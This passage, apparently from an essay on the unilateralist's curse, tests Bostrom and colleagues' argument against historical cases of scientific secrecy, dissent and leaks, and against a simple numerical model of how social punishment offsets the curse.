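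The biological cases mostly fall within these exceptions. Reviewers assessed the mousepox proposal before the research began, but raised no concerns beyond routine containment. The influenza board could consider publication risks, but it entered the dispute only after the experiments were finished. Both cases suggest that having an institution is not enough unless it considers publication risks early. Breit's committee considered them for uranium research, but more than a year after Szilard first proposed secrecy to colleagues at Columbia.

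### The argument from history

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people who defied their society have done far more good than harm. It cites Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. The essay also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a principle of conformity would only slow progress further.

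Several of these examples don't fit the model. Schindler and Tubman opposed people who did not share their goals, so those people's refusal to act wasn't evidence that acting was wrong. Petrov's decision prevented a possible escalation, whereas the curse concerns people who start something that others would have left alone. Semmelweis's case fits better, because other doctors also wanted their patients to live and disagreed about the facts. But doctors could try washing their hands and stop if it didn't help, so a mistake would have done little harm.

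The essay also claims that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people widely understand the harms and well-meaning unilateralists matter little. The events of 1939 count against this. Most leading physicists doubted that a bomb was practical, and Joliot's team published without any wish to help weapon makers. Szilard, the dissident, argued for secrecy. A principle of following prevailing opinion would probably have favoured publication in early 1939.

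Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. That would explain a misleading impression, but it doesn't show that unilateral action was harmful on balance. If one act in ten gains 100 and the other nine lose 5 each, most attempts fail but the net gain is 55.

Their reply about offsetting pressure is more convincing. Suppose five naive holders each face a punishment for releasing that is as bad to them as losing one unit of value. Each then releases only if their estimate is above 1, close to the best cutoff for five holders, 1.13. The group releases 11% of findings worth −1 and withholds 3% of findings worth +1. If each holder also adds a correction of 1.13, the group withholds half of the findings worth +1. Punishment can therefore happen to provide the caution needed to offset the curse, and adding the full correction would then do harm.

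Bostrom and colleagues suspect that such pressure has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because prizes now reward originality. A commenter on the essay says that unilateral action may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because modern technology can do irreversible damage. Another replies that people in any age could have said the same.

In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that humanity may simply have been lucky, an explanation the journal version leaves out. Luck seems unlikely to last through centuries of separate decisions, but those decisions may all have depended on one gamble, that science and innovation would turn out well. If so, a good record is weaker evidence that the policy was wise. This explanation is possible, but it could excuse almost any historical record that contradicts the theory. If past unilateralists were lucky, people should now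 conform more, but if they were offsetting excessive deference that still exists, conforming more could make decisions worse.

Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers is a harder case, because an imagined vote among colleagues with access would probably have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include more people, such as the American public, many of whom might have wanted the leak. Widening the vote makes sense because people with access to government secrets may share an interest in keeping them. The 2013 paper warns that conformity could help powerful groups protect themselves, and gives the example of a criminal cartel whose members each hesitate to break ranks.

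Counting more people's judgments doesn't always favour release. It might have supported Ellsberg, but in 2011 it brought in an advisory board that opposed full publication of the influenza papers. Holders therefore need to decide whose judgments count before they know each group's answer. Otherwise they can choose the group that agrees with them.

Outsiders also can't judge a secret they haven't seen, and showing it to them may amount to releasing it. The 2013 paper suggests that the holder imagine how they would vote if they knew the contents. But an imagined vote may only reflect the holder's own opinion.
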